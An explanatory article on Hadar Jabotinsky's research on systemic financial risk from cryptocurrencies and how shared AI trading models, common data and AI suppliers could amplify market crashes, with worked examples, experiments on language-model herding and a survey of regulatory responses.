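# Hadar Jabotinsky on systemic risks from algorithmic and AI-driven finance

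## Jabotinsky's work on financial regulation and systemic risk

Hadar Yoana Jabotinsky is an Israeli scholar of law and economics, a field that uses economic reasoning to judge the effects of legal rules. She writes about banks, securities markets, crypto-assets and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Her work often addresses systemic risk, the risk that trouble at some firms or in some markets disables the financial system and harms the wider economy. Technology may create new ways for this to happen. In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders, and banks and funds that rely on the same or similar AI models may all decide to sell at once, which would lower prices for everyone. Jabotinsky developed her account of systemic risk in her work on cryptocurrencies, and how far it applies to AI depends on its details.

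Before her doctorate, Jabotinsky was chief legal adviser, board secretary and compliance officer at Euro-Trade Bank, headed the regulation section of Bank Leumi, and worked as a legal adviser and compliance officer at HSBC's Israeli branch, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's profile *Hadar Jabotinsky*. Her doctorate, from a European programme in law and economics based in Hamburg, Bologna and Rotterdam, dealt with the structure of financial supervision, meaning which authority oversees which firms. She then founded the Hadar Jabotinsky Center for Interdisciplinary Research of Financial Markets, Crises and Technology in collaboration with Tel Aviv University Law School, according to the author's note to Jabotinsky (2018), *The Regulation of Cryptocurrencies*, a post on Oxford's law faculty blog.

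### Costs that fall on others

A bank may not guard against its own collapse carefully enough, because its owners bear only part of the losses. Suppose a bank can earn an extra $10 million a year by keeping less cash in reserve. The smaller reserve adds $4 million a year to the losses its owners should expect from a failure, and $20 million a year to the losses that other banks, depositors and borrowers should expect. The owners take the risk because they come out $6 million ahead, even though society as a whole loses $14 million. Economists call the $20 million an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who have no part in it.

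Those outside losses spread through the claims that firms hold on one another. In her 2020 article on cryptocurrencies, Jabotinsky reasons that a firm's value depends on what other firms owe it, that the worth of those debts depends on the debtors' stability, and so on along the chain. One failure can then "bring down other large financial institutions in a chain reaction". *How Crisis Affects Crypto*, which she wrote with Sarel, quotes the passage at length.

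Jabotinsky and Sarel apply the same reasoning to cryptocurrency trading and give three reasons why traders would ignore the stability of the system. Traders may not care what happens to others. They may care but leave the effort to everyone else, since a stable market also benefits those who contribute nothing to it. Or they may lack the information or skill to tell whether the market is stable. Better disclosure would help only with the last of these problems, so an externality is a stronger ground for regulation than ignorance alone.

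### A threshold for new rules

Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens that people trade directly with one another, with no central bank in charge. Jabotinsky posted the first version of her main paper on them, *The Regulation of Cryptocurrencies*, in February 2018 and published the final version in the *Fordham Intellectual Property, Media & Entertainment Law Journal* (Jabotinsky, 2020). She separates tokens that really are currency from "securities disguised as currency". A security is a tradable investment such as a share or a bond, and securities law mostly works by making the issuer register and disclose information. A token that pays its holder part of a firm's revenue works like a share, whatever its issuer calls it, unlike a token that people use only to pay for things.

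Jabotinsky would apply ordinary securities regulation to tokens that are securities. For all others, she wants only anti-fraud measures to protect investors, unless the cryptocurrency "starts increasing systemic risk in the general financial system".

The case for holding back probably rests on a view that Cohen and Jabotinsky set out in *Nudge Regulation and Innovation Policy*. They point out that regulators often know too little about a young technology to weigh costs against benefits, and that strict rules at that stage may kill it before its market matures. They add that such rules may also fail to protect consumers if regulators write them without understanding the technology.

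Jabotinsky and Sarel later suggested two indicators for judging whether a market has crossed the threshold. The first is size, which is a poor guide on its own because it can change quickly. Estimates put the crypto market at about $2 trillion in August 2021 and below $1 trillion in June 2022. The second is the market's links to the rest of finance, which carry losses in both directions. They point to the asset manager Fidelity, which had mined bitcoin for several years, and to Coinbase, a crypto exchange whose shares trade on Nasdaq and which investors valued at about $85 billion on its debut.

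Waiting is a problem, though, because the strength of connections that look harmless in calm markets may only become clear in a crisis, when a new rule comes too late or does damage of its own. This problem arises in Jabotinsky's own research with Sarel.

### The Covid-19 study

Before 2020, the common view was that cryptocurrencies were a safe haven, an asset that holds its value when shares fall, because their prices had moved only loosely with the stock market. The pandemic was the first major crisis to test that view. Jabotinsky and Roee Sarel, a law-and-economics scholar at the University of Hamburg, asked how cryptocurrency investors responded as the virus spread and what the response implied for regulation. They posted a first draft on 23 March 2020, twelve days after the last date in their data. The *Hastings Law Journal* published the final version in February 2023.

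The data cover the 100 largest cryptocurrencies on each day from 1 January to 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Stopping there keeps most of the later government responses out of the picture. For each token and day Jabotinsky and Sarel recorded the trading volume and the market capitalisation (the token's price times the number in circulation), and set them against worldwide counts of Covid-19 cases and deaths. Their fullest model of market capitalisation has roughly this form, for token *i* on day *t*:

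*value(i,t) = a(i) + b₁·new cases(t) + b₂·existing cases(t) + b₃·existing cases(t)² + controls(t) + error(i,t)*

The term *a(i)* is a separate constant for each token that absorbs permanent differences, such as bitcoin being far larger than the other tokens. The controls are the S&P 500, the dollar's exchange rates with the euro and the yuan, the gold price and the day of the week. The squared term lets the relationship curve. If b₂ is positive and b₃ is negative, token values rise with the number of cases and then fall, with the peak at −b₂/(2b₃).

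Jabotinsky and Sarel found that the market capitalisation of tokens followed an upside-down U as cases rose. On average, each new case was associated with a gain of between $26,170 and $59,330 in a token's market capitalisation, depending on the controls, and each new death with a gain of $1.68 million to $2.66 million. Because tokens vary enormously in size, these averages are a poor guide to the gain for a typical small token. Jabotinsky and Sarel estimate that the gains began to reverse at roughly 50,000 recorded cases, and their published coefficients imply a similar peak, at around 53,000 to 55,000. When the virus began to spread faster again towards early March, money did not return to cryptocurrencies and the market kept falling.

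An incidental result of the study is more important for systemic risk. In one version of the model, token values rose and fell with the S&P 500, and a one-point rise in the index was associated with about $286,000 more in a token's market capitalisation. Trading volume rose as shares fell. Jabotinsky and Sarel infer that investors left the stock market for cryptocurrencies, which were losing value too. In their summary for Columbia Law School's blog, *How the Covid-19 Pandemic Affected the Cryptocurrency Market* (2021), they wrote that investors did not recover in crypto the money they had pulled out of shares. Investors who wrongly believe they have found a safe haven could therefore deepen a crash in the market they are leaving.

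This evidence is weaker than the 7,100 observations suggest. Case counts and the S&P 500 are the same for every token on a given day, so the sample really contains 71 days of a single episode. The standard errors account for one token's results being related from day to day, but not for all the tokens moving together on the same day, which Jabotinsky and Sarel report. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the printed one. The link with share prices is also fragile, since its sign flips and it is no longer statistically significant when deaths replace cases in the model. Jabotinsky and Sarel acknowledge the main limit, that they did not directly test whether cryptocurrencies pass risk on to other markets, and they call their evidence on this point an initial indication.

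The reversal has several possible causes. Investors may have sensibly moved into what they thought was a safe asset, then moved out when the spread of the virus seemed to slow. Large holders may have pushed prices up to attract buyers and then sold to them, a fraud known as pump-and-dump. Criminals may have used the confusion to move money. Or investors may have herded, ignoring their own information to follow others.

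Herding matters most for the argument about AI. Jabotinsky and Sarel distinguish herding caused by psychological bias from herding that is rational but mistaken, where an investor sees others buying and wrongly concludes that they are better informed. Both kinds help to inflate a price bubble and then to burst it when investors start following each other in selling. Their example is a bank run, in which depositors withdraw one after another until the bank has no reserves left. They think cryptocurrencies are especially prone to herding because reliable information about a token's worth is scarce and the trades of large holders are easy to watch.

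As evidence, they point out that most tokens followed the same curve even though the tokens serve different purposes, which careful buyers would have noticed. This suggests herding, but correlated behaviour, in which many firms or people buy or sell the same things at the same time, would also appear if every investor had read the same frightening news and reacted independently. Daily market totals cannot distinguish herding from independent reactions.

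Jabotinsky seems to have come to favor intervention more strongly between 2020 and 2023. In an April 2020 post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, Jabotinsky and Sarel (2020) advised regulators to observe the market carefully and avoid policies that are hard to reverse. By 2023 they wrote that the main question was no longer whether to intervene but how, given the reasons for intervening, above all systemic risk. Their data do not show that cryptocurrencies had crossed the threshold Jabotinsky set in 2020. Their conclusion rests more on the growing ties between crypto firms and ordinary finance than on the regressions.

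### What she has written about AI

Jabotinsky appears to have published no full account of how trading algorithms or shared AI models could destabilise finance, though she may have given one in an interview or a talk. The closest places to look are her posts for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School's blog on corporations and capital markets. The blog's page *Hadar Y. Jabotinsky* lists eleven posts from 2017 to 2025, on subjects that include cryptocurrencies, the blacklisting of a crypto service, sustainability rules for banks and a copyright ruling against the AI company Anthropic. None is about AI in financial markets.

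Her longer papers on AI are about its use in law. In *Co-Authoring with an AI*, Jabotinsky and Sarel tested ChatGPT days after its release to see how scholars could use it for legal writing and what journals should require them to disclose. Finance appears only in footnotes, which cite another scholar's mention of algorithmic traders and note that some Wall Street banks had restricted ChatGPT. Jabotinsky and Lavi, in *AI in the Courtroom*, accept AI as an aid to lawyers and judges but reject it as a replacement for them.

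In a 2020 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Nissim Cohen and Jabotinsky listed AI-based decision-support products among the disruptive technologies that regulators have to deal with, along with blockchain and automated cars. Their general warning about strict rules early in a technology's life therefore applies to AI as well.

Everything else is inference from her work on cryptocurrencies, and some parts of that work apply more readily than others. The externality argument needs almost no change. A bank that adopts the same trading model as its rivals gets the benefit of a good model, but others bear most of the risk that the banks will all sell together, so the bank has too little reason to choose a different one. Jabotinsky has not written this, but it follows from what she and Sarel say about traders, provided that shared models make firms act alike. Other researchers have proposed that they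 might. The policy note *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* lists model uniformity among the features of AI that could amplify financial risk.

Her argument about herding is harder to apply to algorithmic trading. In Jabotinsky and Sarel's account, herding requires investors to see what others are doing, but two funds that run the same model on the same data can sell at the same second without knowing about each other. Better information about tokens might calm investors who copy one another, but it would not stop two identical programs from selling at the same time.

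## How trading algorithms and shared AI models could spread losses

Shared AI models could spread losses in stages. When several banks and funds use similar models, or feed different models the same data, their programs respond to bad news with similar sell orders. There are too few buyers at the going price, so it falls. Investors who bought with borrowed money then face margin calls, which are demands from lenders for more cash or collateral because the assets behind the loan have lost value. Those who cannot pay must sell, which starts a fire sale, in which forced selling pushes prices down and forces others to sell. The losses then reach firms that never used the model but own the same assets. These losses travel through prices, even between firms that have no dealings with each other, unlike in the chain reaction Jabotinsky describes, where losses travel through the debts that firms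 owe one another.

Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2021 to 2025, warned that many firms might come to depend on the same underlying model or data supplier and so make the same decisions. He called this herding, but his usage combines two causes of correlated behaviour. In herding proper, traders copy one another, while in model monoculture, many firms rely on the same or similar models, data or suppliers. Evidence that AI traders do not copy one another would therefore count against herding but not against monoculture.

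### An illustration with 100 traders

The figures here are an illustration and do not come from Jabotinsky. Suppose that N traders each place an order whose size varies around zero with variance s², and that any two orders have correlation c. The variance of the total is the N separate variances plus c·s² for each of the N(N − 1) ways of pairing one trader with another:

*variance of total order flow = N·s²·[1 + (N − 1)·c]*

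If 100 traders each place an order with a standard deviation of s = 1, the standard deviation of the total is 10 when the orders are independent, because most purchases and sales cancel out, and about 55 when their correlation is 0.3. A bigger market does not solve the problem, because with 1,000 traders the total's standard deviation divided by the number of traders drops from 0.10 to 0.03 if the orders are independent but stays at about 0.55 if the correlation is 0.3.

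Suppose one unit is $10 million and every $100 million of net selling lowers prices by 0.5%. On a bad day, when net selling is two standard deviations above normal, independent traders sell a net $200 million and prices fall by 1%, while correlated traders sell about $1.1 billion and prices fall by 5.5%.

A fund that does not use the model might own $100 million of shares, bought with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of debt, from a lender that requires the fund's own money to be at least 8% of its holdings. After a 1% fall, the fund has $9 million of its own in $99 million of shares and does not have to sell. After a 5.5% fall, it has $4.5 million in $94.5 million of shares, which is less than 5%, and it must sell about $38 million of shares to get back to 8%. Twenty such funds would sell about $765 million of shares in total, which would lower prices by almost another 4% and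 put all twenty below 8% again.

The illustration leaves out bargain hunters, who might step in and stop this spiral. It also assumes a correlation of 0.3 without showing that shared AI models would produce it, which is the hard part of the argument.

### When a shared supplier fails

Losses could also spread if an AI service that many firms use failed, even if the firms' trading strategies had nothing in common. If it failed on a busy day, a market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy and sell, might withdraw its offers because it could no longer price its risks. A fund might stop buying because it could not check its exposure, and a bank might hold back loans. Each would be acting prudently, but buyers and lenders would withdraw at the same time. A faulty update might do more harm than an outage, because firms might not notice that the numbers were wrong.

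Dependence on a few AI suppliers is likely to grow because advanced AI is expensive to build. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, expect the largest banks to develop their own systems while mid-sized ones buy from a small number of vendors. Some evidence suggests that investors already rely on one supplier. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, cite research that used ChatGPT outages to show that investors' use of it affects trading and market outcomes. Those effects fall far short of a crisis, and there seems to be no documented case of an AI supplier's failure causing one.

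Cyberattacks can also cause shared systems to fail. According to press reports cited in *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), the AI company Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, on weaknesses that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered within minutes. A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published a joint report on the 2010 crash that autumn.

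Investors were already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, according to the passages of the report that TraderPlanet reprinted. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. It sold all the contracts within 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

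Under the rule, the program tried to sell more when trading was heavy, on the assumption that the market could absorb more. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If other traders then passed the same contracts back and forth and volume doubled, it would try to sell 9,000, even though there were no new buyers.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund company's program responded to the rising volume by selling more.

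The regulators described two shortages of buyers, one in E-Minis and one in individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value. Some shares changed hands for a penny or less and others for $100,000. At 2:45 an automatic safeguard paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and buyers began to return. The Dow closed down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

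The high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not start it. They sold only 2,000 contracts, compared with the fund company's 75,000. However, they sold into a falling market and traded rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume that the program was following. The fund company's order does not fully explain the crash either, because it made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini trading and might have gone unnoticed in a calmer market. The exchange that lists the contracts defended the order as legitimate hedging.

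The flash crash is good evidence that trading programs can react to each other's trades and spread a fall in prices from one market to another within minutes. It does little to show that a monoculture is dangerous, because one firm's badly designed program triggered it, rather than a model that many firms shared. It also didn't become a systemic crisis, since most of the fall reversed the same day.

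### Why speed and common data could make a crisis worse

Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, describe an AI-driven crisis as a game. The players are many investors, a share µ of them AI systems and the rest human. Each investor either stays or runs, by selling or withdrawing money. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches θ, which represents the strength of the financial system. Running pays nothing. Staying costs k and pays b if there is no crisis, so an investor who stays gains b − k without a crisis and loses k in one.

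No investor knows θ exactly or can be sure what the others will do. An investor who is indifferent between running and staying considers every possible share of runners equally likely. For that investor, the chance of avoiding a crisis is θ, so staying is worth b·θ − k on average. This is zero when θ = k/b. If investors have precise information, they all run when the system's strength θ is below k/b and all stay when it is above.

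Speed changes this threshold. In the model, a human who tries to run gets out only with probability p, because of delays and falling prices, while an AI system always gets out. The threshold becomes

*θ\* = (k/b)·[(1 − µ)·p + µ]*

The part in square brackets is the share of investors who would get out if everyone tried to. If k/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 when all investors are human and 0.40 when half are AI, so a system with a strength of 0.35 would survive in the first case but collapse in the second. Any technology that helps people leave faster, such as a phone app for moving deposits, would have the same effect, because the result doesn't depend on intelligence.

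Common data is a separate danger. If investors all see the same signal and trust it much more than their private information, the single threshold can disappear. Over some range of θ, everyone will stay if they expect the others to stay and run if they expect the others to run, and the common signal can move them from one to the other. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI makes this more likely, because firms tend to adopt whichever model designs work best and train them on overlapping data from vendors such as Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P Global. This is plausible, but they assume the similarity without measuring it. They predict smaller day-to-day price swings but more severe crises, which might take minutes or hours rather than the days or weeks earlier ones took.

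### Putting a number on the danger

Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen try to estimate how much AI adds to losses in a crash. Their 2026 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, has the same main title as the policy note mentioned earlier but is a separate work. At its centre is a measure of feedback:

*r = φ·ρ·β / λ′*

- φ is the share of institutions that trade with AI.
- ρ is how similar their AI signals are, from 0 (the errors are independent) to 1 (every system receives the same signal).
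- β is how strongly a wrong price changes the real value of the asset. A low share price can hurt a company, for example, by making its borrowing more expensive.
- λ′ is price impact, or how far a given amount of buying or selling moves the price.

Each dollar of initial loss causes r dollars of further loss, which cause r² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − r) dollars. Meng and Chen estimate φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and put r between 0.15 and 0.35. At those values of r, a crash that would have cost $100 million without the further losses costs between $118 million and $154 million.

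If β is zero, r is zero too, however similar the models are. Shared models would still make prices more volatile, but losses would not multiply. In this framework, a monoculture is dangerous only if falling prices themselves cause further damage. One of Meng and Chen's examples is lower collateral values, which also cause the margin calls in the illustration above.

The estimate is shaky because Meng and Chen infer β from how long prices stay away from their estimated fundamental value, a gap that could last for many reasons. Their treatment of λ′, the price impact, is also hard to accept. They argue that it falls as AI spreads and r rises, because market makers can partly predict orders that resemble each other. But a lower price impact means the same amount of selling moves prices less, which ought to make a crash milder.

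The data are the quarterly holdings that 10,957 investment managers reported to the SEC between 2013 and 2024. On a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical proportions, the average similarity between two large managers' portfolios rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 in the years to 2022, with a peak of 0.131 during the pandemic. The rise is consistent with the monoculture explanation, but the growth of index funds or of a few very large technology companies could also explain it. Quarterly holdings are also too infrequent to show how a trading program behaved within a single day.

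People may sell shares in AI companies because they doubt the companies' profits, so a slump in those shares would not be evidence of AI-driven trading. Showing that AI drove a fall would require records of which programs sold, what data they used and whether they shared a model.

### Do language models herd?

Hansen and Lee, two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, tested herding directly. They repeated a 2009 experiment that had used 32 finance professionals in London, this time with language models as the traders. The traders deal in an asset that starts at a price of 50 and turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see all earlier trades. Each says whether they would buy, sell or do nothing if the signal is good, and what they would do if it is bad. One trader then acts, the price adjusts, and the next period begins.

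In one version, everyone knows there is news about the asset, the price adjusts fully to each trade, and following the crowd is never profitable. In another, the market maker who sets the price thinks news is unlikely and adjusts the price slowly, so copying earlier buyers can be profitable. Hansen and Lee averaged the results of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

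| | Finance professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal, news certain | 46% | 61% |
| Herded, news certain | 5% | 0% |
| Followed own signal, news uncertain | 51% | 97% |
| Herded, news uncertain | 6% | 0% |

When news was uncertain, herding was the most profitable choice in 37% of the models' decisions, and they missed it every time, so their avoidance of herding did not come from good judgement. In one case, the price was 62 after a run of mostly buy orders. Claude 3.7 ignored the information in the earlier trades and valued the asset at 70 on a good signal and 30 on a bad one. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought on either signal.

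These results weaken the claim that AI will make herding worse, at least for general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025. But a trading firm would tune its models for profit, which could bring herding back. After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was the best choice, the models herded in 47% of decisions. In simulated markets where the models had this guidance, prices usually reached the asset's true value faster, but occasionally a wrong early signal led the models to herd in the wrong direction, and the price ended up almost as far from the true value as it could be.

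Hansen and Lee say they leave the monoculture claim aside, and their experiment does not refute it. They give each trader a separate signal, whereas traders in a monoculture would share one. If 100 traders follow independent signals that are each right 70% of the time, about 70 trade in the right direction, and the majority is almost never wrong. If all 100 follow one equally accurate signal, they are all wrong 30% of the time.

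Another of their tests shows what a shared flaw might look like. They reversed the usual signal colors, making red good and green bad. Claude 3.5 then got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good, while Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. Firms that all relied on Claude 3.5 would have made the same mistake at the same time without copying each other.

### A run on a fund

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies a run on an investment fund. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can choose to take out 1 now or stay for a later payment that depends on the strength of the economy, θ. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, and the investors who stay bear the cost. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody leaves but only 0.79 if the other 29 do. Whatever the others do, leaving is better when θ is below 0.5, and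 staying is better when it is above about 0.77.

In some runs, the 30 investors were Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, updating an estimate of what each choice pays. They trained for 500,000 episodes in each of 25 runs. In other runs, the investors were copies of R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and each copy reasoned separately from the same instructions.

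At first the Q-learning programs all left the fund when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default. The fund now paid investors who stayed a larger amount with probability θ and nothing otherwise, so the average payment did not change. The language models behaved almost exactly as before. The Q-learning programs began to leave together even when θ was around 0.8, where staying was better whatever the others did.

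This happens because of how the programs learn. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays, but each default cuts a program's estimate by 10%. Five defaults in a row take the estimate from 1.6 to about 0.94, below the 1 it gets for leaving. Such a streak has only a 1 in 3,125 chance, but is likely to occur at some point in a long training run. Once the program has switched to leaving, it rarely tries staying again, so its low estimate is rarely corrected. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, contrast this coordination, which harms all the programs, with experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to collude and made higher profits.

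The programs in this run on the fund reach the same wrong conclusion because they share a learning rule and are exposed to the same defaults. This is not herding in the strict sense, since they cannot observe each other and each learns only from its own payments. The result is the clearest experimental support for the monoculture claim, although it comes from a very simple algorithm in an artificial market.

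Using the same language model does not guarantee the same order. When θ was between 0.5 and 0.77, copies of the same model with identical instructions responded differently. Some predicted that the rest would stay, and some planned for the worst case. Outside that range, where one choice was clearly better, all the copies did the same thing.

Differences in data also mattered. When Anand and colleagues removed the default risk and gave each Q-learning program a slightly different reading of θ, some programs left and others stayed at values of θ where previously all had left or all had stayed. With default risk and almost identical readings, nearly all the programs left again. A monoculture is therefore probably most dangerous when firms share both the model and the data it learns from.

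## Regulating for the stability of the whole system

A supervisor who inspects trading models one firm at a time can approve every one of them and still miss the risk from correlated orders, because testing a single program cannot reveal how its orders correlate with those of others. In the earlier illustration with 100 traders, correlation made the total of their orders vary far more, but each trader's own orders varied by the same amount with or without it.

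Microprudential rules are meant to keep each firm sound, while macroprudential rules are meant to keep the whole financial system stable. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) apply this distinction to the authorities' own use of AI, which can help with microprudential work.

Firm-level rules can even make firms more alike. In *The European Union's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, Keller, Martins Pereira and Lucas Pires (2024) give the example of international capital standards, which relied heavily on credit rating agencies before the 2007–2009 financial crisis. The agencies had reasons to inflate their ratings, and their models misjudged the risks, so banks that followed the rules shared the agencies' errors. Something similar could happen with AI if supervisors published a detailed standard for a safe trading model and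 every firm bought the same product to meet it.

### Bans, blacklists and rules set in advance

Jabotinsky appears to have proposed no macroprudential measure specifically for AI or algorithmic trading. Her closest work is *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies That Scare Us* (Packin and Jabotinsky, 2024), an article about how governments treat technologies they fear, written with Nizan Geslevich Packin, a law professor at Baruch College in New York. The article defines a ban as a legal prohibition, which governments usually impose through legislation or executive orders. A blacklist is a list of people or firms that a regulator considers undesirable, usually because they broke a rule. Being listed can damage their reputation and credit rating as well as restrict their business.

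Bans on new technology are often short-lived. New York City's schools banned ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the ban in May. Italy's data protection authority banned it in March 2023 and lifted the ban a few weeks later. Blacklists can also be hard to enforce. In August 2022 the US Treasury blacklisted Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments, for allegedly helping to launder over $7 billion. Tornado Cash is essentially code, and it reportedly processed more than $2 million the next day.

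Packin and Jabotinsky argue that regulators in a hurry may overuse both tools. This can stifle innovation, and it gives the industry, which often understands the technology better than regulators do, no time to work out its own solutions. They also warn that large firms treat fines as a cost of doing business, since misconduct is still profitable when the fine is smaller than the gain. They want regulators to punish the responsible executives as well as the firm when conduct is illegal. If it is legal but undesirable, they want regulators to publish clear rules and let firms adjust before enforcing them.

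Selling at the same time as everyone else is normally legal, so shared trading models would belong in the second group. Packin and Jabotinsky's argument suggests that regulators should tell firms in advance how much reliance on a common model is too much, and what they must do about it, rather than ban the model or blacklist its supplier. A sudden blacklisting could also cause the simultaneous selling it was meant to prevent. If 50 funds used the model, all 50 would have to replace it at once, and many might sell while they did so.

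Their trust in industry expertise is harder to apply here because a fund may know its own model better than any regulator, but it doesn't know its rivals' models. It also has little reason to pay for a different model when most of the benefit would go to others.

### Slowing a sell-off

The most detailed list of measures comes from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. Its December 2025 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, proposes recalibrating capital and liquidity requirements, improving circuit breakers and adjusting central banks' crisis lending facilities. It also proposes making AI providers and users bear an appropriate share of the risk, which would address the externality directly. The committee says these proposals need further analysis.

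A circuit breaker halts trading after a sharp price move. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second pause was enough for buyers to start returning. Danielsson and Uthemann's model of a run suggests that a halt could also help the financial system survive. In the earlier example, in which half the investors were AI systems, the strength the financial system needs to survive would fall from 0.40 to 0.30 if a halt left the AI systems no more likely to get out than the humans.

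But a trading halt doesn't change the models, so programs that receive the same data when trading resumes may start selling again. Investors can also sell in another market that is still open, and those who expect a halt may sell sooner, while they still can. A stock exchange also can't stop depositors from withdrawing money from a bank.

Capital buffers help at the next stage, when falling prices force indebted investors to sell. In the earlier illustration, a fund held $100 million of shares, funded with $10 million of its own money and the rest borrowed, and a 5.5% fall in prices forced it to sell about $38 million of them. If it had started with $15 million of its own money, the same fall would have left it with $9.5 million in $94.5 million of shares, or about 10%. That is above its lender's 8% minimum, so it would not have had to sell anything.

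This works only if the fund is allowed to use its buffer. If the regulator made 15% a strict minimum, the same fall would force the fund to sell about $31 million of shares to get back to 15%, almost as much as before. Macroprudential regulators therefore need to let firms run their buffers down in a crisis, and firms need to believe that regulators will do so. Liquidity buffers, which are holdings of cash and easily sold assets, also work only if firms can use them. They protect less than they seem to if every firm holds the same "easily sold" assets.

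The right size for a buffer is also hard to know. A firm that estimates its potential losses from its own trading history may underestimate them, because that history may not include a day when its rivals' programs all sold at the same time as its own. Neither kind of buffer would restore an AI service that had failed.

### Finding out which firms share a model

In a standard stress test, supervisors give banks a bad scenario, such as a 30% fall in share prices, and each bank works out its own losses. To detect correlated behaviour, supervisors would also have to ask each firm what its models would do next. Suppose 20 funds each say they would sell $40 million of shares after a 5% fall. Each answer looks harmless, but the sales total $800 million. If every $100 million of selling lowers prices by 0.5%, prices would fall another 4%. The supervisors would then give the funds the lower price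 and ask again, until the selling stopped or the funds ran out of money.

Such a test is only as reliable as the firms' answers. Keller and colleagues note that most AI systems in finance have never faced a financial crisis or an abrupt market shock, and that firms may delay retraining them because of the cost. Supervisors would also need to run the test many times on language models, because in Anand and colleagues' experiment, copies of one model with identical instructions made different choices when neither choice was clearly better.

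Information is also scattered among countries. *How financial authorities best respond to AI challenges*, a November 2025 VoxEU column setting out Danielsson and Uthemann's proposals, recommends that authorities build their own AI systems and use federated learning to train models across borders. In federated learning, each authority trains a model on its own data and shares what the model has learned, typically as changes to its numerical settings, without sharing the data. This could reveal patterns that no national supervisor would find alone, but it would not help if none of them had collected data on which models firms use.

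Better prediction creates a new problem because firms respond to it. In *Financial Regulation and AI*, Clayton and Coppola (2025) study a regulator who must choose between a model that forecasts systemic risk accurately but gives little insight into its causes and one that explains the causes better but forecasts less accurately. In their framework, investors change their portfolios in response to the regulator's choice of model and the rule attached to it.

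Suppose a regulator demands more capital from funds whose reported shareholdings look too similar. The funds could sell some of the shares and buy derivatives that gain and lose value with those shares. Their reported holdings would then look more diverse, and the regulator's model would predict less risk, but the funds would still lose money together.

The rule therefore needs careful design, but prediction is still useful. Clayton and Coppola show that even a purely predictive model can leave society better off, and that accurate forecasts are more valuable when the regulator also understands the effects of its interventions. Their neural network, which represents investors and assets as a network of holdings, predicted trades outside its training data with state-of-the-art accuracy. A regulator could use such a tool to decide where to look for common positions, then examine the firms before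 imposing a charge.

### Supervising common suppliers

If many firms buy AI from one company, supervisors could examine that company directly instead of asking each customer about it. Keller and colleagues suggest that AI suppliers can become systemically important by the usual international criteria: size, how easily others could replace the service, and links to other institutions. In practice, they write, authorities apply such labels almost entirely to traditional financial firms. US regulators can designate some other companies for closer supervision, but practical and legal barriers often make this difficult.

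The EU has strengthened its rules since Keller and colleagues completed their analysis in February 2023. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, allows European authorities to oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to finance. This oversight should make outages less likely and recovery faster.

Official oversight of suppliers would do less about monoculture. An overseen supplier's models would fail less often, but the supplier may also look safer and win more customers, so more firms would depend on the same models. The supplier may know little about how its customers use its models, and the customers may know little about how the models work. To reduce correlated behaviour, supervisors would have to combine information from both, and perhaps require large firms to keep a second model from a different supplier. A second model would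 cost money and might behave like the first, especially if both were trained on the same data.

### Central banks at machine speed

Central banks can stop a fire sale by lending against assets that firms would otherwise have to sell, or by buying those assets. They usually have time to decide on the terms. A crisis that developed in minutes would leave them very little time, so the VoxEU column calls for intervention facilities that can respond at machine speed.

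Such a facility could have terms agreed in advance and start lending automatically when, say, prices fell by a set amount while trading volume rose sharply. The central bank would then not have to assemble a committee during a crash. If investors trusted the facility, some would not run, because they would expect others to stay.

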